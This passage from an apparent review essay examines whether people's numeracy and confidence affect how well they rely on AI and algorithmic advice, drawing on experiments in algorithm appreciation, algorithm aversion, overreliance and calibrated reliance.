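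Kumaran mainly measured separation, but one result also shows very poor calibration. On MMLU-Pro, a hard set of questions, Gemma 4 31B rated its confidence 100 out of 100 on more than 98% of its answers. None of the four models got more than about 49% of those questions right, so a user who trusted those ratings would have accepted a wrong answer about half the time or more. These four models answered without reasoning first and are weaker than the best models of 2026, so stronger models may be better calibrated. But confidence also predicted commitment better than correctness in four reasoning models.

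Numerical skill can still help a user check a model's record. She could note every answer with a stated confidence of 90% and count how many turn out to be right. Ten answers would be too few, because a model that is right only 60% of the time has about a 17% chance of getting at least eight of them right. She would also need to find the right answers some other way, which for many questions takes knowledge of the subject more than numerical skill.

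### Research on numeracy and AI tools in the United Kingdom

The fullest argument that people need numeracy to use chatbots comes from *Count on It* (Tuckett-Jones, Rangarajan and Bishop, 2026), a report by the British think tank Policy Connect, supported by the accountancy firm KPMG and the charity National Numeracy. Interviewees from business, education and the public sector said that users need a sense of scale, an understanding of proportions and percentages, and some grasp of probability. With these skills, a user can notice that a figure is implausible or recognise that an answer is only likely to be true.

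The project also surveyed 2,069 adults aged 18 to 75 in April 2026. Among those who had heard of AI tools, only 25% agreed that people need good numeracy skills to use them, and 36% disagreed. More people, 42%, agreed that good literacy skills are needed. Tuckett-Jones and colleagues conclude that the public doesn't recognise how much numeracy matters.

But the question was about using AI tools, not judging their answers. A person who asks a chatbot to rewrite a letter needs little numeracy, so many of those who disagreed may have been right. Tuckett-Jones and colleagues reply that numeracy matters even for questions without numbers, because language models work from statistical patterns rather than verified facts. This seems overstated. To use a chatbot carefully, a person needs to know that it can be wrong, which she can learn without understanding probability.

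The report's evidence on errors also suggests that skills other than numeracy matter at least as much. It cites an evaluation by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union in which 45% of AI assistants' responses had at least one significant problem. Poor sourcing was the most common, affecting 31% of responses, while inaccuracy affected 20%. To catch a bad source, a reader has to open it and read it. Numeracy matters more when the answer contains a risk, a price or a statistic.

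The survey didn't test numeracy or the ability to find mistakes, so it can't show whether numerate people judge AI answers better. In it, 72% of respondents said they were confident with percentages, fractions and proportions, but Tuckett-Jones and colleagues warn that such ratings probably overstate skill. They cite a separate survey of 8,021 adults in which 60% rated their own numerical ability as high but only about 40% scored highly on a test. The size of that gap depends on the cut-offs for "high".

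In Policy Connect's interim findings, *AI, Numeracy and Social Mobility* (2026), Tuckett-Jones and colleagues are especially worried about poorer people who use AI without the numeracy to question it. However, trust in AI was higher in professional and managerial households (67%) than in the lowest social grades (45%), and more people in the better-off group were confident with percentages (80% compared with 60%). Part of the difference in trust may arise because better-off people use AI more, and users trust it more than non-users do. Among respondents who had used AI tools, 77% considered them trustworthy for accuracy. Still, the figures give no reason to think that uncritical trust is mainly a problem among people who find numbers hard.

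## Do people with more numerical skill rely more on models?

Experiments that measured both numerical skill and reliance have had opposite results. In one, skilled people moved further towards an algorithm's advice than less skilled people did. In two others, skilled people were less willing to use a statistical model, although it was more accurate than they were. The experiments differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell why their results conflict.

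### Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it is more accurate than people. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less likely to choose it over a less accurate human forecaster. Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give advice more weight when it seems to come from an algorithm than from a person. Logg, Minson and Moore introduced this term in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) and found the tendency in several tasks.

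Participants made an estimate, saw advice and then made a final estimate. Logg and colleagues gave everyone in a task the same advice, but told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions could be true, because the advice was usually an average of earlier participants' estimates, and averaging is a simple algorithm. The table shows the average weight participants gave the advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted).

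| Task | People | Algorithm label | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict songs' places in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess the same man's weight (university sample) | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Other researchers did not expect this. Logg and colleagues asked 119 academics to predict the result of the dating task. On average, the academics expected the algorithm label to lower the weight on advice by 0.14.

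Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion are compatible. Someone may prefer an algorithm's estimate to a stranger's and still prefer her own to either.

### Skill and advice about a man's weight

Logg and colleagues report a link with numerical skill only for the first task in the table. The man in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, and the advice was 163. After giving their final estimates, participants took an 11-question numeracy test. Among people who thought the advice came from an algorithm, the correlation between numerical skill and weight on advice was 0.21 (p = 0.037). Among those who thought it came from people, the correlation was −0.12, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.225).

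A correlation of 0.21 means skill accounts for only about 4% of the variation in how far people moved. With about 100 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.39.

Comparing the two labels is more informative than looking at either correlation alone, because skilled people who moved towards 163 pounds just because they recognised it as a good estimate should have done so whichever label they saw. A standard test of the difference between the two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.02, so skilled people seem to have responded to the label itself. But Logg and colleagues also checked several other possible influences, including age and the difficulty of the task, and they had not registered a plan for this experiment in advance, so the result needs repeating.

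### Skill and predictions of maths scores

Dzieżyk, Hetmańczuk and Traczyk (2020), in *Algorithm aversion*, found the opposite in two studies of Polish speakers. They built a statistical model that predicted 15-year-olds' percentiles in an international maths test. A student at the 70th percentile did better than 70% of the others. The model used five facts about each student: gender, socioeconomic status, whether the student had repeated a year, how often they played online games, and how many pages they had read before the exam.

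The first study had 100 participants. They learned that the model typically missed by 20 percentiles. They then practised on 16 students, typing in the model's prediction for each. For each of 30 new students, they saw the five facts and chose either to make their own estimate or to use the model's, which they hadn't yet seen. Nobody found out how accurate any estimate was. At the end, the participants took the four-question Berlin Numeracy Test (BNT).

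Participants chose the model only 33% of the time, and people with higher BNT scores chose it less often. The coefficient for skill was −0.29 for each extra right answer, with a 95% interval from −0.58 to 0. The coefficient is in log-odds, so it needs converting into a percentage. For a typical participant, meaning someone in the middle of the range of general willingness to use the model:

log-odds of choosing the model = −0.90 − 0.29 × (BNT score − 1.81)

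The 1.81 is the average score. At a score of 0, the log-odds are about −0.38, which is a 41% chance of choosing the model. The chance falls to 28% at a score of 2 and 18% at a score of 4. Between scores of 0 and 4, the chance would fall from 54% to 10% at one end of the interval and would not fall at the other.

Participants' general willingness to use the model also distinguished them much more than skill did. A difference of one standard deviation in that willingness corresponded to 1.71 in log-odds, compared with 1.16 for the whole range of the BNT, from no right answers to four.

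The second study, with 181 people, gave a similar coefficient of −0.35, and its interval also just reached zero (−0.70 to 0.01). Weighting the two results by their precision gives about −0.31, with an interval from −0.54 to −0.09. This combination is rough because only the second analysis held numerical self-confidence constant. Still, chance is a less likely explanation for two similar results than for either one alone.

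In the first study, estimates were about 6.5 percentiles closer to the truth when participants chose the model, and the difference was almost the same in the second. Skilled people's reluctance therefore added only a little error. The drop from 41% to 18% is 23 percentage points, and 23% of 6.5 is about 1.5 percentiles of extra error per student.

Even that may be too high. On 1,067 other students, the model's predictions were off by 20 percentiles on average, only about 3 better than the 24 people in a pilot study who predicted on their own and were off by about 23. The 30 students in the main task may have been unusually easy for the model to predict, or participants may have chosen to use the model for the students it predicted best.

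### The result for numerical self-confidence

In their second study, Dzieżyk and colleagues also gave participants the Subjective Numeracy Scale (SNS), the usual measure of numerical self-confidence. They had suggested that skilled people might use the model less if they were confident in their own ability and more if they weren't.

People with higher SNS scores chose the model slightly more often, with a coefficient of 0.04 per scale point and an interval from −0.03 to 0.11. Scores could run from 8 to 48 because Dzieżyk and colleagues added up the eight answers instead of averaging them, and one standard deviation was about 6.3 points. For a typical participant in the control group, being one standard deviation more confident would raise the chance of choosing the model from about 18% to 21%. The interval around that 21% runs from 15% to 30%, so the study can't rule out an effect of confidence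 in either direction.

It also doesn't test the researchers' suggestion that the effect of skill depends on confidence. That would require an interaction between the two, like the one Peters and colleagues used for financial outcomes, and the published model has none. The SNS also partly measures how much people like numbers, and someone who likes them may be happy to use a statistical model whether or not she thinks she is good at maths.

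### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The table compares the experiment in which skilled people relied more on an algorithm with the two in which they relied less.

| | Logg and colleagues | Dzieżyk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Guess one man's weight | Predict 30 students' maths results |
| Decision | How far to move towards advice already seen | Own estimate or the model's, before seeing it |
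| Information about accuracy | None | Misses by 20 percentiles |
| Skill test | 11 questions | Four harder questions (BNT) |
| Reliance of skilled people | Higher | Lower |

The effect of skill on reliance could depend a great deal on whether people can combine their own estimate with the model's or must pick one. Suppose a skilled participant thinks that she typically misses by 19 percentiles and that the model misses by 20. If their errors are unrelated and she can combine the estimates, she should give the model a weight of 19² / (19² + 20²), or 0.47. If she has to pick one, she should always pick her own. Someone who thinks that she misses by 21 percentiles should give the model a weight of 0.52 if she can combine the estimates, and should always pick the model's if she can't. A small difference in self-confidence would therefore barely change the weight people give the model, but could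 reverse their choice.

Logg and colleagues tested part of this explanation in their third experiment. They asked 403 people to estimate a US state's rank by number of airline passengers and to choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. Participants chose a statistical model's estimate 88% of the time when the alternative was another participant's, and 66% of the time when it was their own. People were less likely to choose the model over their own judgement, but most still did, so the need to choose can't by itself explain why Dzieżyk and colleagues' participants used the model only about a third of the time.

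Participants' knowledge of the model's accuracy may explain more. In the airline task, they read that it was "a sophisticated model, put together by thoughtful analysts", but read nothing about its errors. In the maths task, they knew that it missed by 20 percentiles. A numerate person might notice that this is unimpressive, since guessing 50 for every student would miss by only 25 on average if students are spread evenly across the percentiles. She might reasonably expect to do better than the model, although people in fact did worse. Less skilled participants may not have known how to judge the figure, and Dzieżyk and colleagues acknowledge that some may have misread it as a percentage error.

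The accuracy of the advice about the man's weight is a less convincing explanation. The advice was almost perfect, but participants had no way of knowing that, and skilled people did not favour the same number when it was labelled as human advice.

Skilled people may also have felt more expert at one task than the other. Everyone in the Polish studies had been to school, and those who were good at maths may have thought they knew what makes a student good at it, whereas few people think they are good at guessing strangers' weights. Neither team reports whether participants felt expert at the task, but Logg and colleagues' fourth experiment shows that experts can be poor at taking advice. It compared 70 professionals in US national security with 301 online workers on a weight estimate and three forecasts, such as whether the United Kingdom would formally start to leave the European Union by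 July 2017. The professionals gave much less weight to advice than the online workers did, whether it came from an algorithm or from other people. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were also less accurate.

This comparison is only indirectly relevant to numerical skill. The professionals forecast events for a living, but Logg and colleagues don't report whether they were better with numbers. They were also older and almost all men. Among all participants, those who were more certain that they knew what an algorithm is took less advice from both algorithms and people. This may reflect general self-assurance more than skill.

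Dzieżyk and colleagues offer another explanation. People who care much more about being almost exactly right than about how large a big miss is may prefer their own estimates, because these vary more than the model's and will sometimes be almost exactly right. Skilled people might be more inclined to take this gamble. The bonus for the three most accurate participants in the second study could encourage gambling, but the link with skill was about as strong in the first study, which had no bonus.

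An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving everyone a numeracy test and the same task, then randomly varying whether they combine their own estimate with the model's or choose between the two, and whether they are told how accurate the model is.

### Cognitive reflection and advice from AI

The explanations based on accuracy assume that skilled people judge a model's accuracy differently than less skilled people do. Research by Heather Yang at MIT gives some support for this, although it concerns cognitive reflection, the habit of questioning a first answer. An early report, *Cognitive style impacts preference for advice seeking from AI* (Yang and Gosline, 2019), found that people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test more strongly preferred an algorithmic adviser to a human one.

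Yang's *Who resists algorithmic advice?* describes four studies with 2,450 people in total. More reflective people were more likely to seek advice from AI, partly because they expected it to be more accurate than a human adviser. An abstract for a talk at Harvard describes the same pattern but counts 11 studies and over 2,400 participants. Neither abstract gives the size of the effect. People may also decide that they like AI first and then rate it as accurate, which weakens the evidence that expected accuracy explains the pattern.

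Reflection-test questions require some arithmetic, so these results fit the finding that skilled people gave more weight to the algorithm label. They don't contradict the Polish studies, because Yang compared AI with another person, while Dzieżyk and colleagues compared a model with the participant. A reflective person may think a model is better than most people but not as good as she is.

A much larger meta-analysis, covering 163 studies and over 80,000 participants, also points to beliefs about accuracy. It found that people favour AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the decision doesn't seem to need tailoring to the individual (described in MIT Sloan, 2025). According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, people are averse to AI if either condition is missing. This could explain why people were reluctant to let a model judge individual students from five facts. It would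 explain why skilled people were more reluctant than others only if they also thought less of the model's ability or more of their own.

### More reliance and better reliance

Even a consistent link between skill and reliance would not show that skilled people use models well. Suppose two doctors each disagree with a model about 40 scans, and the model is right about 20 of them and the doctor about the other 20. Each doctor switches to the model's answer on 20 scans. The first switches on 18 scans where the model is right and two where it is wrong, so she gets 36 right in total. The second switches on ten of each and gets 20 right, the same as if she had always or never switched. The two doctors rely on the model equally often, but only the first can tell its good advice from its bad advice.

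In the weight-guessing experiment, relying more on the advice was better because the advice was nearly perfect. Everyone saw the same advice, so the experiment doesn't show how skilled people would respond to a bad estimate. If the algorithm had estimated 230 pounds, they might have noticed the error and ignored the advice, or they might have trusted the "algorithm" label and done worse than everyone else.

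People can also prefer algorithms and still use them too little. In another experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues explained that the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's estimates, while the human advice came from one person chosen at random. They calculated that participants should have put a weight of 1 on the algorithm and 0.5 on the person, but participants actually put 0.34 and 0.24.

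In other cases, ignoring an algorithm is the better choice. In the experiment with security professionals, participants forecast whether a North American or European country would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016. The advice was a 12% chance, but one did so on 29 December. Someone who ignored the advice and said 50% would have made a much better forecast.

The Polish studies allow a rough check on whether skilled people chose the model at the right times. If they did, their final estimates should have been more accurate than those of less skilled people who chose it equally often. For each extra right answer on the BNT, the difference in error was 0.00 percentiles in the first study (interval −0.45 to 0.46) and −0.13 in the second (−0.54 to 0.29). These results show no sign that skilled people were better at estimating the scores or at knowing when to use the model,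 though the intervals are consistent with a small advantage.

Experts have done better than lay people on at least one measure of overreliance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on decisions about tutoring. When both groups saw wrong labels from an AI system, the overreliance rate was 66% for tutors and about 76% for online participants (p = 0.03). Without AI suggestions, the groups did not differ significantly. This is evidence about knowledge of teaching, not numerical skill. A tutor who distrusted every label would also have had a low rate, so the result doesn't show that tutors recognised the wrong ones.

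### Right and wrong answers from language models

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) measured the numeracy of people who used a chatbot to answer difficult questions. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model from OpenAI, for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right for exactly three of the four.

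Participants could partly tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong. Their final accuracy was 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer.

Numeracy had a correlation of 0.25 with accuracy, but numerate people could have scored higher because they accepted the model's answers more often, knew more or tried harder, rather than because they were better at spotting its mistakes. In the fuller statistical models, numeracy did not significantly predict any outcome, including how far people moved towards the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues tested only the overall effect of numeracy, not whether it mattered more when the model was wrong.

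They also read the 72 conversations after which a participant was right even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the right answer from its replies to several questions. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time. Getting a chatbot to contradict itself about contract law takes persistence and careful reading, and there is no obvious reason why numerical skill should make people much better at it.

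Numerical skill should help more when the questions are numerical. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven reasoning problems like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test. About two-thirds could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others. Participants who consulted the chatbot followed its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong.

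Shaw and Nave gave participants a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, but did not measure numeracy. Among people who consulted the chatbot, a score one standard deviation higher went with about 77% lower odds of following a wrong answer. Numerically skilled people would probably show a similar advantage, since many of them could solve such problems themselves and notice when the chatbot was wrong, but this is an inference from a different ability. The result also covers only wrong answers, so it does not distinguish people who spotted the chatbot's errors from people who rejected everything it said.

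None of these studies shows that people with more numerical skill are better at telling a model's right outputs from its wrong ones. The numeracy questionnaires that von Felten and colleagues set aside in their class-imbalance experiment could provide some early evidence, but the experiment had 46 participants, so they could reveal only a large effect of skill.

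## Do people who are more confident rely less on models?

People are less likely to follow a model when they are sure of their own answer to the question at hand. Thinking you are good with numbers is a different kind of confidence, and researchers have hardly studied whether it has the same effect.

### Three kinds of confidence

A patient guesses that her risk of heart disease is 30%, then sees a model's estimate of 12%. She may be confident with numbers in general (high numerical self-confidence) but unsure of her guess (low task confidence). She may also feel certain that she understands how the model reached 12%, which is a third kind of confidence.

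If she doubts her own guess, she has a good reason to move towards the model's 12%. If she thinks she understands the model, she may accept its figure because the reasoning seems sound, or reject it because she thinks she has found a flaw. Thinking she is good with percentages gives her no direct reason to accept or reject the figure, since she may still know nothing about hearts.

Researchers also use "self-confidence" for people's estimates of their total score and for their ratings of their skill at a particular job, so it helps to check which question participants answered in each study.

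### Trust compared with self-confidence

John Lee and Neville Moray argued in 1994 that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job themselves. The idea came from experiments in which operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, either by hand or with automatic controllers. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), Lee tracked operators' trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. A statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's personal bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers. The biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation.

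This time-series model can use earlier behaviour to predict later behaviour, so some of its success may reflect habit. The confidence was also specific to running one particular plant, which is much closer to task confidence than to a general belief about numbers.

The idea that more confident people rely less on models didn't always predict what operators did. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (1992), Lee and Moray report that very few operators switched to automatic control when disturbances made manual control difficult, even when staying with manual control led to a catastrophic failure. Operators did switch to manual control when faults disabled the automatic controllers. Those who kept manual control during the disturbances may have stayed too confident in their own control, or they may have wanted to keep it regardless.

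### Confidence in a particular answer

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured task confidence directly. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles made of patterns with one panel missing. The students chose from eight possible panels, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, saw an AI system's answer and could then change their own. The students had read that the AI was right about 76% of the time.

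The analysis covered 206 trials in which the student and the AI disagreed. Students adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was 1 and 35.9% of the time when it was 5. After accounting for whether the student and the AI were right, each extra point of confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). Over the four points from 1 to 5, this compounds to about 89% lower odds (0.58⁴ ≈ 0.11).

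Cohen and colleagues decided on this analysis after the experiment, so it needs repeating. The odds ratio also combines differences between puzzles with differences between students. A student may keep the answers she is sure of and change the others, and students who are more confident overall may change fewer answers than their classmates. Only the second pattern would show that confident people rely less on models, and 27 students are too few to establish it.

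Confidence also affects whether people ask for advice at all. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 American adults to plan four events, such as a camping trip. Before planning each one, participants rated their confidence in planning it themselves and in the AI's information about it. They could then press a button to see a plan written by GPT-4, and did so 81% of the time.

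People who were one standard deviation more confident in themselves had about 81% lower odds of asking for the plan, while those one standard deviation more confident in the AI had about five times higher odds. These effects are almost equal and opposite, which fits Lee and Moray's idea well.

Self-confidence mattered less once people had the AI's plan. Colombatto and colleagues scored how similar each person's final plan was to the AI's, from 0 to 1. The score fell by only 0.03 for each standard deviation increase in self-confidence, and more than half of the plans scored above 0.8. Confident people may therefore never see advice that they would have largely copied.

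### When it is right to ignore a model

A person who ignores a model because she is confident may be making a good decision. In the puzzle experiment, the published accuracy figures imply that the AI was right on 108 of the 206 disagreements. Confident students would have gained by keeping their answers if those answers were mostly right. Cohen and colleagues don't report the accuracy of those answers, and they acknowledge that the link between confidence and reliance doesn't show that students relied on the AI at the right times.

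*Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) argues that people should trust either themselves or the AI, whichever is more likely to be right about the case at hand. A model with a 60% chance of being right is still worth following if the user's own chance is 55%. But people have to estimate their own chance, and the paper cites evidence that self-confidence is often a poor guide to it.

Suppose two doctors, Anna and Beth, each check 200 scans for a disease. Each is 90% sure of her answer on 100 scans and 60% sure on the other 100. A model is right on 80% of the scans at both confidence levels. Both doctors keep their own answer when they are 90% sure and take the model's when they are 60% sure.

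| | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 100 scans where she is 90% sure | 90 | 75 |
| Right on the 100 scans where she is 60% sure | 60 | 75 |
| Total right without the model | 150 | 150 |
| Total right with the model | 170 | 155 |
| Total right if she always accepts the model's answer | 160 | 160 |

Anna is calibrated, because her confidence matches her accuracy at both levels. Beth is right equally often whether she is sure or not. The two doctors have the same average confidence and the same unaided accuracy, and they ignore the model equally often. Yet Anna does better than the model alone, and Beth does worse.

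Asking the doctors for their total scores wouldn't reveal the difference, because both could correctly say that they got 150 scans right without the model. Anna's confidence helps her decide when to ignore the model because she is more confident in her correct answers.

She also needs her confidence to be at the right level. If she were 85% sure of the answers she now rates at 60%, her confidence would still be higher on her better answers. But she would keep all 200 of her own answers and get only 150 right.

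Most people's confidence is probably more useful than Beth's. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports how well confidence separated people's right answers from their wrong ones, using the area under the curve (0.5 is chance). The average was 0.75 for people without AI and 0.70 for those who had AI without extra feedback. Differences across the five study conditions were not statistically significant. On this measure, Anna would score 0.70 and Beth 0.50. The researchers had to exclude anyone who got every question right or every question wrong, including 64 of the 146 people in the group without AI.

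### People who overestimate their performance

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) is the best-known study of overconfidence and reliance on AI. In it, 249 online participants answered logical reasoning questions, each with four possible answers. They answered each question, saw an AI system's advice and then gave a final answer. After six questions, they estimated how many they had got right. The AI's advice was right on four of the six.

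He and colleagues classed 101 people as overestimators because their estimates were higher than their actual scores. The table shows the average results for the first six questions.

| Participants | Final accuracy | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | Switched when the AI was right | Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimated their score | 72% | 50% | 65% | 67% |
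| Estimated it correctly | 61% | 53% | 58% | 41% |
| Overestimated it | 45% | 32% | 27% | 27% |

Participants who overestimated their own performance followed the AI less and missed much of its good advice. He et al. conclude that this overestimation leads to underreliance, but relying less on the AI could also have made people overestimators. Suppose two participants each expect to get four questions right. One accepts all the AI's answers and gets four right, so her estimate is accurate. The other rejects the advice and gets only two right, so she counts as an overestimator even though she was no more confident than the first.

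The last column is also hard to explain by overconfidence. Overestimators were the least likely to keep their own right answers, whereas overconfident people should be good at keeping them. Poor reasoning would explain both their low scores and their failure to tell good advice from bad. People with low scores also tend to look overconfident for statistical reasons, as critics of the Dunning–Kruger effect point out. But the AI gave only two wrong answers in the first six questions, so each person's figure in the last column depends on very few decisions.

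He and colleagues could have run a better test with the data they had. Half of the participants answered six more questions without training in between. The researchers could have grouped these participants by their estimates on the first six questions and measured their reliance on the last six.

### Using AI and judging one's own performance

If using AI makes people overrate their own ability, that could change how they use AI next time. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues asked 246 people to solve 20 problems from the American law school admission test with AI. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), AI raised their scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their scores by about 4 points. People with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately.

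These people were estimating how well they had done with AI, so their estimates reflect trust in the AI as well as confidence in themselves. Someone who thinks she got 17 right may rely on ChatGPT too much if she credits it for the score, or start to ignore it if she credits herself. People might also have overestimated their scores without AI, so the 4-point overestimate alone doesn't show that AI was the cause.

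*Designing Against Deskilling* reports less worrying results. Its 704 participants predicted their scores on a six-question test, and the average prediction was too low in every condition. People without AI underestimated their scores by an average of 0.93 points, compared with 0.53 for those who had AI without extra feedback. The differences among the five conditions were not statistically significant (p = 0.22). Comparing only these two groups would give a p-value of about 0.04, but with ten possible pairs of groups, one such result could easily arise by chance. The study therefore provides little evidence that AI raises people's estimates of their own performance, though it doesn't rule out a small effect.

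In a second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues tested how AI advice affects task confidence by randomly assigning 146 of 300 people to see it for the second and third of four events they planned. Average self-confidence after the task was no different with advice than without it (p = 0.999), so the figures don't support a general increase, although the researchers conclude that the advice raised people's confidence in themselves. The advice only weakened the link between people's confidence before and after planning an event (p = 0.042). People who started out unsure became slightly more confident than similar people without advice, and those who started out confident became slightly less so.

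The effect also did not carry over to new tasks. Everyone planned the fourth event without advice, and before it, the two groups' self-confidence had changed by the same amount since the first event.

In an experiment by Li and colleagues, described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, people who worked with an AI that expressed high confidence stayed more confident in their own judgement after they stopped using it. Colombatto and colleagues used an AI that gave a plan without a stated confidence level, which might explain why their results differ.

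### Tutors and lay participants

Experts may ignore advice because they are confident, which is one explanation *AI Knows Best?* offers for its results. In the study, 47 tutors and 48 online participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, and the AI's labels were right 80% of the time. The table shows how often each group was wrong, first without AI and then with the AI's label.

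| | Tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on questions where the AI's label was wrong | 52% → 66% | 54% → 76% |
| Wrong on questions where the AI's label was right | 25% → 21% | 22% → 13% |

Even when the AI's labels were correct, they influenced tutors less than they influenced the online participants, which suggests that tutors gave all the AI's advice less weight. Their accuracy didn't justify ignoring it, because without AI they answered 70% of questions correctly, compared with 71% for the online participants and 80% for the AI.

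The researchers didn't measure confidence, so we can't tell whether it explains the difference. Tutors may have distrusted AI more without being any surer of themselves. They were also younger, averaging 22 years old compared with 39 for the online participants, who may have been more used to following instructions in paid studies. To test the explanation, researchers would need to ask both groups how sure they were before showing them each label.

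Perceived expertise can also affect how people use an AI's advice, even if the AI doesn't change how confident they are in the task. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) studied an AI that declined to advise on some questions. This made people with low perceived expertise less likely to accept the advice it did give, but not people with high perceived expertise. The study found no evidence that declining to advise changed how confident people were in their own first answers. That finding covers only the effect of the AI's behavior, so people with more perceived expertise may still have been more confident from the start.

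### Confidence in one's understanding of the model

People who think they understand a model may rely on it more, but the evidence is weak. Colombatto and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in working with the AI, which is related to understanding it but not the same. Their answers correlated at 0.77 with their confidence in the AI's information, so this type of confidence may be hard to separate from trust. The researchers therefore combined the two measures, and people with higher combined scores asked for advice more often.

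Cohen and colleagues measured self-assessed understanding in two further experiments, one with visual puzzles and one with verbal reasoning problems. Each group had 20 students, and the AI was right on six of ten questions. The table compares groups that saw a written explanation from a language model with groups that saw the AI's probability for each possible answer.

| Task and information | Self-assessed understanding (1–5) | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Gave the right answer when the AI was wrong |
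|---|---|---|---|
| Visual, explanation | 4.10 | 84% | 16% |
| Visual, probabilities | 4.21 | 76% | 38% |
| Verbal, explanation | 4.40 | 89% | 48% |
| Verbal, probabilities | 3.26 | 55% | 35% |

On the verbal problems, the group that felt it understood more also made better use of the AI. On the visual puzzles, the two groups felt they understood about equally well, but the group that saw explanations corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. That difference could be due to chance, since a test across all the visual groups that saw AI predictions gave a p-value of 0.055. The researchers don't report whether individual students who felt they understood more were more likely to follow the AI. We can't infer this from the group averages, because the information on the screen could have affected understanding and reliance separately.

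### What this implies for numerical self-confidence

Findings about people's confidence in a particular task are only weak evidence about people who think they are good with numbers. Dzieżyk and colleagues provide the only direct estimate. In their study, people with higher numerical self-confidence chose a statistical model slightly more often, but the estimate was too imprecise to tell whether the effect was positive or negative.

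Some studies have measured other general beliefs people hold about their ability. In Colombatto and colleagues' first experiment, people who rated themselves as better at planning events asked for the AI's plan less often. Among those who asked for it, self-rated ability did not significantly predict how closely they followed it. Participants rated themselves at the end of the experiment, so what they had just done may have affected their ratings. In an earlier study of a strategy game, described by He and colleagues, people who said they knew the task well trusted an assistant more but relied on it less.

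In both studies, people rated themselves on the task they were doing. Numerical self-confidence is less specific. It might affect how much a person relies on a model when forecasting a percentage, but there is less reason to expect an effect when she is deciding whether a scan shows a tumour. People who are confident with numbers may also find a model's figures easier to deal with, which could make them use it more.

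Numerical self-confidence could still reduce reliance by making people surer of particular answers, but this effect would probably be small. In *Math Anxiety and Metacognition*, people one standard deviation higher in self-rated numerical ability were about 3 points more confident on letter puzzles, on a 100-point scale. One step on Cohen and colleagues' five-point scale equals about 25 points on that scale. If confidence affected reliance as it did in their experiment, 3 extra points would multiply the odds of adopting a model's answer by 0.58^(3/25), or about 0.94. This would lower a 60% chance of adopting the answer to about 58%.

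The link with task confidence may be stronger when the task involves numbers. If the difference were 10 points instead of 3, adoption would fall from 60% to about 55%. This calculation assumes that confident people differ from unconfident people in the same way that one person's confident answers differ from their unconfident ones, which nobody has shown. Even a drop of 5 percentage points would be hard to detect in a study as small as Dzieżyk and colleagues', which had 181 participants.

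## What helps people rely on a model when it is right and not when it is wrong?

Researchers testing a remedy for poor reliance need to score people's responses to right and wrong advice separately. If the model is usually right, a remedy can make people's decisions more accurate just by getting them to agree with the model more often, even if they get no better at noticing its mistakes.

### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

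Schemmer and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their formulas. Two ratios describe what a person does in a judge–advisor experiment when either she or the model starts out right, but not both:

relative AI reliance = cases where she switches to the right answer / cases where she was wrong and the model was right

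relative self-reliance = cases where she keeps the right answer / cases where she was right and the model was wrong

Suppose a doctor checks scans for a disease. On 20 scans, her first answer is wrong and the model's is right, and she switches to the model's answer on 12. Her relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 0.6. On another 10 scans, her first answer is right and the model's is wrong, and she keeps her answer on 7. Her relative self-reliance is 7/10, or 0.7. Both scores would be 1 if she always switched in the first case and never in the second.

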